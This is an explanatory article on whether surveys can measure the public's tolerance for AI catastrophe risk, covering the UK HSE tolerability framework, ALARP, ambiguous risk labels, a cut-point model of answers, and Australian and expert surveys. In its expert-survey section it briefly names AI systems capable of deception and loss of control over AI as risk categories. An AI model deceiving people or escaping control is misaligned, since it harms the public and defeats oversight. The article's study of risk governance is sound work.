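# Can the public say how much risk of AI catastrophe is acceptable? Problems with tolerability scales

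## Why ask the public how much AI catastrophe risk is acceptable?

An AI catastrophe is an event caused by AI that kills a very large number of people, up to the extinction of humanity. Researchers have argued for years about how probable such an event is. A smaller body of work examines how high that probability could be before ordinary people would refuse to put up with it. Survey respondents either name a probability themselves or label a given one on a tolerability scale, an ordered set of words such as acceptable, tolerable, intolerable and unacceptable. Governments and AI companies could in principle use the answers when they decide how safe a system has to be before anyone builds or releases it.

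Much of the recent polling followed a public argument in September 2026. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at OpenAI and then at Anthropic, two of the leading AI developers, resigned with a post that accused the labs of "gambling with our lives". The post drew more than 110 million views, according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment*. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on alignment (getting AI systems to do what people intend), publicly backed Coxon and put the odds of human extinction within the next decade at over 10%. Specialists were already familiar with estimates of that size. Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel prize for work on neural networks, had previously given 10% to 20%. Most other people had never heard such numbers, and pollsters began surveying the public within weeks. The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy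 humanity* (2026) reported one survey, and CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reported another, in which Americans wanted AI development slowed but not stopped.

### What people believe and what they would tolerate

Hubinger's 10% is a belief about how large the risk is. Axios added a claim about values, that almost nobody would tolerate a risk of that size from a plane, a drug or a nuclear reactor. Polls often don't distinguish between how large people think a risk is and how much risk they would accept.

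In 2023, Grace and colleagues asked AI researchers a pure belief question: what probability do you put on future AI advances causing human extinction, or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power for the human species? *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2% from 1,321 answers. (The mean is higher than the median, or middle answer, because a minority gave very large answers.) These answers don't show whether the researchers thought a 5% risk was acceptable. Finding that out requires a tolerance question, like the one Noetel (2026) reports in *Australia's AI safety gap is 4,000 times bigger than you think*. Half of the Australians surveyed would refuse even a 1% risk of catastrophe in exchange for a solved climate and twenty more years of life.

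The two answers can vary independently. Two people may both believe that the risk is 5%, but one may accept that for the sake of new medicines while the other finds it abhorrent. Two others may agree that any risk above 1 in 10,000 is unacceptable but disagree about halting AI, because one estimates the risk at 20% and the other at one in a million. A decision requires both numbers because it depends on whether the estimated risk is above or below the limit.

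Polls about concern don't show how much risk people would accept. In Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 73% of Americans were very or somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival. Someone who puts the risk at 1 in 1,000 and finds that outrageous can give the same answer as someone who puts it at 40% and is fairly calm about it. Priorities are a poor guide too. *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (Jain, 2026) found that 27% of US voters thought AI extinction likely, while only 6% ranked AI among their top two issues. The "don't care" in that title is an inference, since voters who find the risk intolerable might still leave AI out of their top two because paying rent is more urgent or because no candidate seems able to do anything about it.

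### Reading a probability

A probability is a number from 0 (impossible) to 1 (certain). People also write it as a percentage, "1 in X", or a power of ten.

| Percentage | "1 in X" | Power of ten |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1 in 10 | 10⁻¹ |
| 1% | 1 in 100 | 10⁻² |
| 0.01% | 1 in 10,000 | 10⁻⁴ |
| 0.0001% | 1 in 1 million | 10⁻⁶ |
| 0.0000001% | 1 in 1 billion | 10⁻⁹ |

An order of magnitude is a factor of ten. A 10% risk is five orders of magnitude greater than a risk of 1 in a million, which makes it 100,000 times as large. In the "1 in X" form, a bigger X means a smaller risk. The size of a difference also depends on whether one subtracts or divides. Going from 1 in a million to 1 in 10,000 adds less than a hundredth of a percentage point, which sounds negligible, but it multiplies the risk by 100.

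Analysts can estimate the risk of air travel by counting flights and crashes. There are no repeated trials in which to count AI catastrophes, so a probability of one expresses how confident somebody is that it will happen, and people disagree. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists published estimates from below 0.01% (Yann LeCun) to 99.9% (Roman Yampolskiy), and states that no "objective" figure is available to settle the disagreement.

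A percentage also means very little without a time period. If the risk is 1% every year, the chance that the event has happened after n years is 1 − (1 − 0.01)ⁿ, or about 9.6% after ten years and 63% after a hundred. A respondent who "accepts 1%" might have any of these risks in mind. Survey questions differ a lot in the period they cover. Hubinger spoke of a decade, Roy Morgan's *Growing majority of Australians believe AI creates more problems than it solves* (2025) asked about the next twenty years, and the question to AI researchers quoted above had no end date.

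Experts also define the harm differently. *The AI Risk Spectrum* attributes part of the enormous spread in their estimates to this, since "doom" can mean extinction, permanent loss of human control, or some wider class of existential catastrophe. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, told Axios there is a 25% chance that things go "really, really badly", which doesn't specify how many people would die.

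Survey conditions also affect the answers. When organisers of a public event at Harvard asked their audience an adapted version of the researchers' question, the median answer was around 50% instead of 5%. Most of that gap probably reflects who attends an event on AI risk, but *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* also lists an added parenthesis containing the word "unimpeded", a switch from free numbers to bins, and two years of AI progress. The effects of these differences can no longer be separated.

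A survey can specify the period, the severity of harm and the efforts made to reduce the risks. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 272 experts estimated the probability of each level of severity over five years. They did this for two scenarios, in one of which governments and organisations make pragmatic, cost-effective efforts to reduce the risks. Questions this detailed would be demanding for someone answering a poll on a phone.

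### Risk thresholds, and why AI lacks an agreed one

A risk threshold is a limit on the estimated risk that a regulator or developer will accept. The fullest treatment of thresholds for AI is *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024), where "frontier" means the most capable general-purpose systems. It defines a threshold as a combination of the likelihood and severity of harm. Its example is a rule that the likelihood of cybercriminals using an AI system to cause a stated amount of economic damage must not rise by more than a stated number of percentage points. To apply such a rule, a company estimates the risk and, if it exceeds the limit, adds safety measures and estimates again. Nuclear and aviation regulators have used numerical limits of this kind for decades.

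A risk threshold needs to specify a period and a list of harms as well as a number. Koessler and colleagues point out that a shorter period calls for a lower limit, because it covers a smaller part of the total risk. A twelve-month period would suit a company's calendar but miss a bioweapon project that takes several years. They illustrate the effect of scope with US rules for rocket launches, which once set separate limits of 30 in a million each for debris, toxic release and blast. Regulators later replaced these with one limit of 100 in a million for all three together. The new number is about three times higher, but it allows about the same total risk because the old limits added up to 90 in a million.

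AI developers have mostly adopted capability thresholds instead, which call for extra safety measures when a model can do a specified thing, such as give useful help to a person who wants to make a biological weapon. Testing what a model can do is much easier than estimating how many people will die as a result. For that reason, Koessler and colleagues want companies to use risk thresholds mainly as a guide for choosing capability thresholds, and not to base a decision on a risk threshold alone. The risk is hard to estimate because there have been few past incidents, scientists understand the systems poorly, and companies and governments each have only part of the relevant information. This limits what any survey can achieve, because even if the public chose the right limit, nobody could yet show convincingly that a given system was under it.

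Regulators in other industries have set risk thresholds by looking at the risks people already run in daily life, copying limits from elsewhere, or (rarely) doing a systematic cost-benefit analysis. Public consultation is not among these methods, and Koessler and colleagues mention it in a single sentence, with the US nuclear regulator's 1983 safety goals as the example. Yet the choices they describe are hardly technical. Somebody has to decide how to weigh harms against benefits, how much the cost of further safety should count, and how cautious to be when all of these quantities are uncertain.

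It has been hard to find anyone who will say how much risk from AI is acceptable. At a 2024 summit in Seoul, 16 companies promised to set out thresholds at which severe risks "would be deemed intolerable", though they could define those thresholds by capabilities. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the safety policies of the twelve developers that had published one, using 65 criteria adapted from industries such as nuclear power and aviation. On the criteria for risk tolerance, meaning the maximum risk a company is willing to accept, Meta scored highest with 22%, followed by OpenAI with 16% and xAI with 13%.

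Several companies describe the harm but not how likely it would have to be before they considered the risk unacceptable. OpenAI defined severe harm in its policy as death or grave injury to thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, but did not say what probability of such harm it would accept. xAI set its threshold for misuse at more than a hundred deaths or over $1 billion in damage, and did not specify a tolerance for loss of control over its systems. Google DeepMind explicitly declined to set acceptance criteria for the risk of misaligned AI. No company stated a tolerance that combined severity with probability, and almost all scored zero on seeking outside guidance or public input about where to set one.

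Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that because they scored written commitments, a company with good private practice but thin documents does badly. They also grant that low scores may be natural in a young field. Anthropic replaced its policy in February 2026, too late for the assessment. Still, outsiders can't dispute a risk tolerance that exists only inside a company.

Many developers also measure a system's risk against a moving baseline, such as their own previous model or a competitor's, rather than measuring its total risk. Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026) warn in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* that total risk can climb undetected this way. For example, ten releases that each add a tenth of a percentage point of risk add a full percentage point together, even though each increase looks small. The review also treats defining acceptance criteria for AI that connect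 to actual harm as an unsolved problem, and lists developers, standards bodies, researchers and affected members of the public among those who should work on it.

Khlaaf and Myers West (2025), in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, give a more political explanation of the gap. In their view, civil society, legislatures and rulemaking bodies have never agreed on a societal risk tolerance for AI, so technologists have set tolerances that suit themselves, citing an arms race with China. Their criticism covers AI safety organisations as well as companies. They share the complaint behind many of these surveys, that the wrong people are setting the limit, but they regard talk of extinction, the danger most of the surveys ask about, as speculative.

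### The case for asking

Supporters of public input first point out that people can choose not to fly but cannot opt out of a catastrophe that might kill everyone. The people who would bear the risk include billions who will never buy an AI product. Consent is one of the recognised grounds for calling a risk acceptable, as Koessler and colleagues note in passing. A survey is a weak substitute for consent, but on this view it is better than not asking the public at all.

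Developers also have a conflict of interest. A developer that releases a risky system collects the revenue, while most of the possible harm falls on other people. Once the system is finished, the developer has a strong incentive to conclude that its risk is acceptable. A company can't avoid this judgment by declining to state a limit, because it accepts some level of risk with each release. The public seems to have noticed the conflict of interest. In a September 2026 Quinnipiac University poll, 74% of Americans said they had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies.

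Supporters of asking the public argue that engineers have no special authority on how much future generations matter, or on what gain would justify a 1% chance of losing everything, so their views on those questions should count the same as everyone else's. Knowing how neural networks work may help a person estimate the probability of disaster, though estimates range from under 0.01% to 99.9%, which suggests that the help is limited.

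### The case against

One objection is that the public may have no existing opinion to measure. Most people have never had a reason to care about the difference between a risk of 1 in 10,000 and one of 1 in 10 million. If a survey asks which they would accept, they will answer out of politeness, but according to this objection they make up the answer on the spot from whatever comes to mind, such as the options on the screen, a number from an earlier question, or a half-remembered fact about lightning. The average of a thousand such answers looks precise but mostly reflects how the questionnaire was designed.

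Some polling loosely fits this picture. In a Quinnipiac University poll (2025), 54% of respondents said they didn't know enough to say whether the people leading AI development represented their interests. The question involved no arithmetic, and it let respondents say they didn't know, which a tolerability scale may not. Not knowing enough about the AI industry is also different from having no view on one's own death.

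The other objection is that even though people have views on acceptable risk, a survey is the wrong way to settle the matter. Chauncey Starr, the nuclear engineer who helped to found modern risk analysis, held that in a democracy the technologist's job ends with measuring the risk. According to Khlaaf and Myers West, American safety limits then came out of long deliberation among elected representatives, regulators and experts. Such bodies can hear evidence on benefits and costs and revise their decisions when it changes, and voters can vote the politicians out. A survey respondent spends half a minute on the question and faces no consequences for the answer. Koessler and colleagues likewise call regulators the most legitimate actors to define thresholds, with companies as second best.

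This second objection is weaker than it looks, at least against surveys with modest aims. Starr himself thought that risk analysis had to interpret public attitudes and values, and a regulator can't interpret them without learning what they are. Few people propose to copy a survey average straight into law. If the worry is only about who makes the final decision, polls can inform the regulator, who then decides.

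If the first objection were true, the regulator would learn nothing from asking the public. Researchers can check it because it is a claim about how people behave. Someone who really has a limit should give roughly the same one whether the survey shows a percentage or "1 in X", and whatever number appears on the screen beforehand.

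## What do "acceptable", "tolerable", "intolerable" and "unacceptable" mean on a risk scale?

To find out whether people have a limit, survey researchers have to give them words to express one. The usual words come from British nuclear regulation. In 1986 Sir Frank Layfield, who had led a public inquiry into Sizewell B, a proposed nuclear power station, recommended that the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), the UK's regulator of industrial safety, publish guidelines on how much risk from nuclear power was "tolerable". Layfield thought that public opinion should underlie the evaluation of risk, and that people had too little information to understand how regulators controlled it. In response, HSE published *The tolerability of risk from nuclear power stations* in 1988 and revised it in 1992 after inviting comments.

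This way of talking about industrial risk was new. Experts had mostly regarded the subject as their own business. Some thought the numbers were too difficult for ordinary people, and others thought most people just wanted to believe there was no risk. HSE thought instead that the people who bear a risk should have a say in whether it is tolerable. It expected them to do this through public discussion, representative institutions and legal processes rather than by ticking a box.

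### The three regions of the UK framework

"'Tolerability' does not mean 'acceptability'," HSE wrote in the revised text. People tolerate a risk when they live with it to get certain benefits, confident that somebody is controlling it properly. They don't consider the risk negligible, and they expect to keep it under review and reduce it further if they can. People accept a risk when they take it "pretty well as it is". A town might tolerate a chemical plant because it employs half the residents and inspectors visit every month. If the visits stopped, the residents could reasonably stop tolerating the plant, even if the official estimate of the risk stayed the same.

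HSE's *Reducing risks, protecting people* (2001) extended the framework from nuclear power to other industries. It divides risks into three regions, which HSE drew as bands across a triangle with the greatest risks at the top:

- **Unacceptable.** HSE rules out the activity whatever its benefits, unless the operator can reduce the risk or there are exceptional reasons for keeping the activity.
- **Tolerable.** People put up with the risk for the sake of things like jobs, cheaper goods or a supply of electricity. In return they expect the operator to assess the risk properly, keep it as low as reasonably practicable, and review it from time to time.
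- **Broadly acceptable.** The risk is about as small as those that people treat as trivial in daily life, and HSE would not usually ask for anything more.

For members of the public, HSE set the two boundaries at annual risks of death of 1 in 10,000 and 1 in a million, as guidelines rather than rigid limits. The framework is still in use. HSE was preparing to republish it as web pages in 2025 and did not intend to change its principles.

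"As low as reasonably practicable", or ALARP, is the duty to keep reducing a risk until the effort and expense of going further are grossly disproportionate to the gain. HSE's *ALARP "at a glance"*, a guide for new staff, describes this as weighing the risk against the trouble, time and money needed to control it. HSE also recounts the key court case, Edwards v. The National Coal Board, in which the Court of Appeal had to decide whether it was reasonably practicable to secure the roof and sides of an underground road in a coal mine. The court held that the risk must be weighed against the measures needed to eliminate it.

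The word "grossly" tilts the comparison towards safety, since a measure that costs somewhat more than it is worth may still be compulsory. In its *Public Protection Guidelines* (2022), the US Bureau of Reclamation, a federal agency that owns many of the dams in the American West, gives an example of a measure that fails the test. Rebuilding a dam's entire spillway to lower the annual probability of failure from 2 in 10 million to 1 in 10 million would halve the risk, but the cost would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit.

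Because of ALARP, a probability alone is not enough to show that a risk is tolerable under the UK framework. Suppose two factories each expose their workers to a risk of 1 in 50,000 a year. One has already done everything affordable, while the other could halve the risk by fitting a cheap guard to a machine. Only the first factory's risk counts as tolerable. If someone later invents a cheap guard for the first factory's machines, that factory will have to fit it too.

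### What a four-label question leaves out

If a survey states only a probability of AI catastrophe, respondents have to imagine the other conditions. One may assume cures for cancer and strict inspections, while another assumes a slightly better chatbot and no inspections. They might then label the same probability differently even if they would agree about any fully described case.

A person who thinks AI companies are reckless can't be confident that they are controlling the risk properly, so by HSE's definition that person can't tolerate it, however small the stated probability. The Quinnipiac poll found that most Americans have little or no trust in the leaders of these companies. An answer of "intolerable" could therefore reflect distrust of the companies much more than a view of the stated probability. Respondents may also not believe that probability, which would make their answers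 similarly hard to interpret.

Even HSE considers more than probability. The vertical axis of its triangle combines the risk to individuals with "societal concerns", meaning the wider reaction to a hazard. In 1993 four young people died on a canoeing trip in Lyme Bay, England. The historic risk of death from adventure activities was low, and the government normally reserved licensing for things like explosives and nuclear installations. But HSE reports that public consultation confirmed people wanted licensing for commercial adventure activities too, and licensing became law in 1996. HSE's explanation is that society expects a very high standard of care from organisations that take young people on such trips.

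HSE believes that society regards some risks as unacceptable because their consequences are too extreme, "however small the likelihood". Human extinction is an obvious candidate, so a respondent who calls every probability of it unacceptable, down to 1 in a billion, may have understood the question correctly.

A scale with four labels has three boundaries, but the UK framework has only two because it has three regions. The extra boundary lies between "intolerable" and "unacceptable", and HSE gives no guidance on where to place it because it uses both words for the same region. HSE calls the top of the triangle "unacceptable", but a few pages later describes a sufficiently frequent accident that kills 50 people as "intolerable". It also places the legal maximum for exposure to certain chemicals on the boundary between tolerable and unacceptable, then calls anything above that maximum "intolerable".

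Ordinary English doesn't settle the order either. "Intolerable" sounds stronger to someone thinking of intolerable pain, but "unacceptable" might sound stronger to someone who has heard a minister use it to announce a ban. There is also a logical argument for putting "unacceptable" lower. If acceptable risks are the ones people would take as they are, then "unacceptable" covers every other risk, both tolerable and intolerable, and a respondent could truthfully choose two labels for the same risk.

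Survey designers can deal with this by printing the labels in a fixed order and defining each in a sentence. They can also ask respondents to rank the four words by severity before showing them any probabilities. If a sizeable minority ranks "intolerable" as the most severe, the analyst should merge it with "unacceptable" and report one category of rejected risks. Merging loses little information, because the UK framework has no boundary between the two.

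The labels also change when others report them. *Agency Defines 'Unacceptable', 'Tolerable' and 'Negligible' Risks*, a report in the trade magazine EHS Today on the launch of the 2001 document, replaced "broadly acceptable" with "negligible". This matters because a company must still reduce a broadly acceptable risk where reasonably practicable, but few people would bother to reduce a negligible one.

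Research on other risk words gives little reason to expect people to interpret these four the same way. In *Words of Estimative Probability* (1964), the CIA analyst Sherman Kent recalled a 1951 intelligence report that called a Soviet attack on Yugoslavia a "serious possibility". Kent had meant odds of about 65 to 35 in favour of an attack. When he asked the colleagues who had agreed on the wording what they had meant, their answers ranged from 20% to 80%. Budescu, Broomell and Por (2009), in *Improving Communication of Uncertainty in the Reports of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change*, found a similar problem among ordinary readers. The panel uses "very likely" for probabilities above 90%, but readers typically took it to mean a probability well below that.

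Both examples are about words for probability. Tolerability labels also express a judgment about whether to put up with a risk, so there is more for people to disagree about. Surveys are meant to measure some of that disagreement, but in the results, differences in what people mean by the labels look the same as differences in their values.

### How a probability becomes a label

A simple model helps to separate the things that could affect an answer. It places probabilities on a line where each factor of ten takes up the same distance, so 1 in 100 is as far from 1 in 10,000 as 1 in 10,000 is from 1 in a million. (This is a base-10 logarithmic scale, with the three probabilities at −2, −4 and −6.) On an ordinary scale from 0% to 100%, readers could not tell the two smaller probabilities apart by eye.

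Each respondent has three cut-points on this line, the probabilities at which they switch from one label to the next. The respondent reads the stated probability, forms an impression of how large it is, and finds the interval into which that impression falls. The label is the name of the interval. If the cut-points are c₁, c₂ and c₃ and the perceived position is x, the rule is:

- "acceptable" if x is at or below c₁
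- "tolerable" if x is above c₁ but not above c₂
- "intolerable" if x is above c₂ but not above c₃
- "unacceptable" if x is above c₃

This assumes that everyone puts the labels in the same order and has the same catastrophe in mind. Here are three invented respondents:

| Respondent | Highest acceptable risk (c₁) | Highest tolerable risk (c₂) | Highest intolerable risk (c₃) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | 1 in 1 billion | 1 in 10 million | 1 in 100,000 |
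| Ben | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10 |
| Carla | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10 | 1 in 2 |

Suppose a survey asks them about risks of 1 in 100, 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 1,000,000, and they perceive all three correctly. Ben finds 1 in 100 intolerable because it lies between his second cut-point (1 in 1,000) and his third (1 in 10). He finds 1 in 10,000 tolerable and 1 in 1,000,000 acceptable.

Suppose something about the survey, such as an unfamiliar number format or a reassuring comparison, makes every risk feel 100 times smaller than it is. A stated risk of 1 in 100 then feels like 1 in 10,000, while the cut-points stay the same.

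| Respondent and perception | 1 in 100 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anna, correct | unacceptable | unacceptable | intolerable |
| Anna, 100 times too small | unacceptable | intolerable | tolerable |
| Ben, correct | intolerable | tolerable | acceptable |
| Ben, 100 times too small | tolerable | acceptable | acceptable |
| Carla, correct | tolerable | acceptable | acceptable |
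| Carla, 100 times too small | acceptable | acceptable | acceptable |

Five of the nine labels have changed, though nobody's values have. Two of the three respondents reject a 1 in 100 risk of catastrophe when they perceive it correctly, but two of the three are willing to put up with it after the shift. A newspaper could report either result as the majority view.

Researchers can't detect this from the labels alone. If s is the shift in perception, measured in factors of ten, then x = log₁₀(p) + s, where p is the stated probability. The label depends only on how x compares with the cut-points, so a shift of s = −2 produces the same table as correct perception with every cut-point moved up by 2. The cut-points would move that far if the three respondents became 100 times more permissive, perhaps after reading about a new cancer drug. To distinguish the two explanations, researchers need other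 evidence about how large the respondents think the probabilities are.

The answers are also coarse. Ben tolerates 1 in 10,000 but not 1 in 100, so his cut-point could be anywhere in between. If a survey reported the midpoint as "the public's limit", that number would depend on which risks the survey asked about. Anna rejects all three risks, which shows only that her limit is below 1 in a million. Someone who thinks no probability of extinction is tolerable would give answers much like hers, but has no cut-point on the line, because a logarithmic scale never reaches zero.

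### Checking whether the answers are consistent

If people really have cut-points, their answers should follow certain patterns, and a survey can check for them cheaply.

A respondent's labels should not become milder as the probability rises. Someone who finds 1 in 10,000 unacceptable but 1 in 100 tolerable has probably misread the numbers, perhaps by assuming that a bigger number after "1 in" means a bigger risk. But three probabilities are too few for a strong test. If respondents chose among the four labels at random, 31% would pass, because 20 of the 64 possible sequences never become milder. With five probabilities, only 5.5% would pass (56 of 1,024 sequences). Merging "intolerable" and "unacceptable" is sensible for the reasons above, but it raises the random pass rate for three probabilities to 41%.

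People should give the same answer when asked the same question twice. Researchers can ask about a 1 in 10,000 risk near the beginning of the survey and again near the end, or ask the same people again a week later. Someone choosing among the four labels at random would repeat their earlier answer about a quarter of the time. Someone with a real but fuzzy limit might move between neighbouring labels when the probability is close to the boundary between them, so a jump from "acceptable" to "unacceptable" is much more worrying than a step from "acceptable" to "tolerable".

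The order of the risks shouldn't matter either, but a risk of 1 in 10,000 may look tiny just after 1 in 100 and alarming just after 1 in a million. Researchers can test for this by randomly assigning half the respondents to see the risks in rising order and half in falling order, then comparing the labels each group gives to 1 in 10,000. If the sample is large, any substantial difference comes from the order. Researchers can also compare only the answers to each person's first question, which nothing earlier on the scale could have affected.

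These checks can interfere with each other. When the risks appear in rising order, respondents can easily choose a harsher label each time without thinking about the numbers, so nearly everyone will look consistent. A scrambled order is a better test of whether respondents give milder labels to higher risks.

The checks can identify bad answers, but passing them all doesn't show that a limit is meaningful or that the answers measure what the survey meant to ask. A respondent who calls everything unacceptable to finish quickly is consistent. Anna, Ben and Carla are also consistent when they perceive every risk as 100 times smaller than it is, because an error that affects all the answers equally creates no contradictions.

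### Do people accept risks, or options?

A deeper objection to these scales comes from *Acceptable Risk*, in which Fischhoff, Lichtenstein, Slovic and colleagues (1981) argued that people accept options rather than risks. Each option carries some risk along with its costs and benefits, so whether a risk is acceptable depends on what else is available.

If the only drug that cures a fatal disease kills 1 patient in 1,000, nearly every patient would still take it. If a second drug then arrived that worked equally well, cost the same and killed 1 in 10,000, patients would refuse the first, though neither its risk nor their values had changed. Whether 1 in 1,000 is an "acceptable risk" therefore has no single answer, because it depends on what other treatments are available. People may also choose the more dangerous of two options because it offers more, without liking the danger.

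HSE's own examples fit this argument. HSE observed that a woman who wants a child will not change her mind on learning that the average risk of dying as a result is about 1 in 10,000. Few people would take that risk for a free lunch. HSE also applies stricter criteria to new housing near a chemical plant than to existing homes. The danger to a resident might be the same in both cases, but the alternatives differ. Refusing permission for new houses is relatively cheap, while making an existing site safer can be very expensive.

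Regulators nonetheless set limits that apply whatever the benefits, and with good reason, since the people who gain from an activity are often not the people it endangers. If a dam supplies cheap power to two million people and might drown a village of 200, the total benefits could outweigh the total costs at almost any level of risk to the village. HSE points out that a purely cost-benefit approach puts no upper bound on risk. It therefore bases the top region of its triangle on fairness, starting from the premise that everyone has an unconditional right to a certain level of protection. It weighs costs against benefits mainly in the regions below.

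These limits depend more on the available options than they appear to. HSE based its criterion for accidents that kill many people on a decision about the industrial installations at Canvey Island on the Thames. Parliament discussed reports on the danger there, and ministers judged that it was just tolerable after improvements. Their decision concerned a specific set of plants, with its own benefits and cost of closure. HSE then made the result a guideline for other major industrial sites, but warned that it may not be valid for very different risks, such as a burst dam or a crush in a stadium. HSE also says that its upper limits on risk to individuals "rarely bite", because most British industries stay well below them and because public concern usually has more influence on the decision.

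So *Acceptable Risk* is right about where limits come from, but a limit can still be useful once somebody has set it. In surveys about AI, the argument applies most strongly to the middle of the scale. "Tolerable" has no clear meaning until the respondent knows what benefit the risk brings and what would happen otherwise, such as a ten-year delay or another country building the same system. The argument applies less to the boundary above which people reject a risk whatever the benefits, because that boundary is supposed to hold for every option. A survey meant to find this boundary should describe it in those words, because a respondent who chooses the bare label "unacceptable" might only mean that they couldn't think of a benefit worth having.

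### Who called a 10% risk "intolerable"?

Researchers and journalists also apply these labels without asking the public. A prominent example comes from *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, the 2026 survey of 272 experts. It used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, see a summary of the group's answers and reasons, and may then revise their own. The survey ran for three rounds between September and November 2025, and 214 experts completed all three.

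The survey covered 24 kinds of risk, from loss of privacy to AI-assisted weapons. For each risk within their expertise, the experts divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic. "Catastrophic" meant, for example, more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or civilisation-scale damage to something like democracy, so a purely financial disaster could count.

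On average, the experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% probability of causing a catastrophe within five years if nobody introduced further safeguards. The highest figure was 21.5%, for AI systems with dangerous capabilities such as deception or weapons design. In the scenario with pragmatic safety efforts, five risks stayed above 10% and all 24 stayed at 5% or more. These numbers may be too high. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* acknowledges that people who volunteer for such a survey may be unusually worried, and that specialists tend to give extreme outcomes higher probabilities than good forecasters do. Forecasting tournaments have produced estimates of 0.01% to 0.35% by 2030, though for a much worse catastrophe that kills at least 800 million people.

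None of these questions asked the experts whether 10% was tolerable. The researchers added that label when they discussed the results, writing that "many risk-governance frameworks" would consider a 10% probability of catastrophe over five years "intolerable", and that this would probably trigger mandatory mitigation. Their conclusion calls the same level "unacceptable" under "most" frameworks. The team's web summary, the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, returns to "intolerable" and uses "most established" frameworks. A trade press article, IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn*, repeated the claim, still without naming any framework. A footnote in the study describes 10% as a reference level for comparing risks, "not an objective threshold".

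The study cites two sources for the claim, both about American dams. One is the Bureau of Reclamation's guidelines, which compare the annual probability that a dam will fail with the number of people who would die. A line on the agency's chart marks where the justification for action starts to increase. The agency states that the guidelines are not a broader claim about what level of risk society should accept. Its engineers may leave a dam above the line if they can make a well-founded case for doing so.

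The other source explains how the US Army Corps of Engineers (USACE) developed its own guidelines, which took their basic approach from the UK framework. The guidelines appear in USACE's *Interim Approach for Risk-Informed Designs for Dam and Levee Projects* (2022), a bulletin in force until October 2024. USACE considers risks above its line for accidents with many deaths "unacceptable except in exceptional circumstances". This is the clearest support for the label, although USACE's word is "unacceptable".

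The arithmetic also supports the researchers, at least for deaths. Spread evenly, the experts' 10% chance of a million deaths over five years is about 2.1% a year. The Bureau of Reclamation's line starts at 1 in 10,000 a year for failures that would kill up to ten people and falls to 1 in a million for the deadliest ones. The yearly risk is about 200 times the first limit and 20,000 times the second. If the experts' estimate is even roughly right, no plausible adjustment would bring the risk under the line.

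The label "intolerable" is harder to justify for catastrophes in which few people die. Experts gave "Inequality and unemployment" an 11% probability of catastrophe even with pragmatic efforts to reduce it, and some may have been thinking mainly of financial losses. USACE considers economic damage but sets no numerical limit for it, so its guidelines can't show that an 11% chance of losing $100 billion is intolerable.

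The consequences don't quite match either. USACE can count a risk as tolerable while the people responsible are making progress on reducing it, but the risk becomes unacceptable if they do nothing. In the UK framework, the law already requires mitigation of a tolerable risk, through ALARP, and an activity in the unacceptable region normally has to stop until somebody makes it safer.

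## What have people said when asked about acceptable AI risk?

Specialists have called a 10% risk of AI catastrophe "intolerable", but no published survey appears to have asked the public to apply the four labels to several probabilities of AI catastrophe. So nobody knows what share of people would call a 1 in 10,000 risk "tolerable", or at what probabilities a typical person would switch from one label to the next.

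The evidence comes instead from related questions. Some researchers have asked people to rate uses of AI as acceptable or unacceptable without mentioning a probability. In *What Makes AI Applications Acceptable or Unacceptable?* (2025), people's collective ratings ranged from highly unacceptable to fully acceptable, and five perceived qualities predicted them very accurately: risk, benefit, dishonesty, unnaturalness and reduced accountability. If the same is true of catastrophes, people might call a 1 in 10,000 risk "unacceptable" partly because AI seems unnatural to them, or because they think nobody would be held accountable for the disaster.

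*Trade-Offs in Deploying Legal AI* (2026) comes closer to asking about tolerance. Respondents read a scenario in which people use generative AI to resolve legal conflicts, rated how acceptable the risk was, and explained the trade-off in their own words. They also rated how plausible the scenario was. The average was 3.68 out of 5, and only 51 respondents gave one of the two lowest ratings. Surveys about catastrophe would also benefit from asking about plausibility, because a person who finds a stated 5% risk absurd may not be answering about a 5% risk.

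### The Australian surveys

The most direct evidence on catastrophe comes from the Survey Assessing Risks from Artificial Intelligence (SARA), which the University of Queensland has run twice. For the first round, in January and February 2024, the researchers surveyed 1,141 adults from a commercial online panel, with quotas for gender, age group and state. They then adjusted the results using multilevel regression with poststratification, which meant modelling how answers varied with sex, age, education and place, predicting an answer for each type of person, and weighting the predictions by the number of such people in the 2021 census. This corrects for having too many graduates in the sample, for example, but not for traits the census doesn't record, such as an unusual interest in technology.

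About a third of Australians thought it at least "moderately likely" that AI would cause human extinction within 50 years. When researchers asked people to choose three priorities for the government's work on AI, the most popular was preventing dangerous and catastrophic outcomes. University of Queensland's *80% of Australians think AI risk is a global priority* contrasts this with a less popular option, "bringing the benefits of AI to everyone". Yet about 40% supported developing AI, while 30% opposed it. These answers suggest that many people want both AI and protection from it, but they don't show how much risk people would accept. Respondents could choose a priority from the list without giving anything up, and the 2024 questions didn't spell out what Australia would lose by putting safety first.

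The 2025 round did name some costs. University of Queensland's *New research reveals a huge AI safety expectation gap* (2026) gives the sample as 933 Australians and cites a technical report compiled on 26 November 2025. The main results, as Noetel summarised them for a general audience, were:

- 94% expect AI systems to meet or exceed the safety standards of commercial aviation.
- 80% would support delaying advanced AI by ten years to reduce catastrophic risk from 5% to 0.5%.
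- A majority would support even a 50-year delay.
- Half would refuse a 1% catastrophic risk in exchange for solving climate change and extending lifespans by 20 years.

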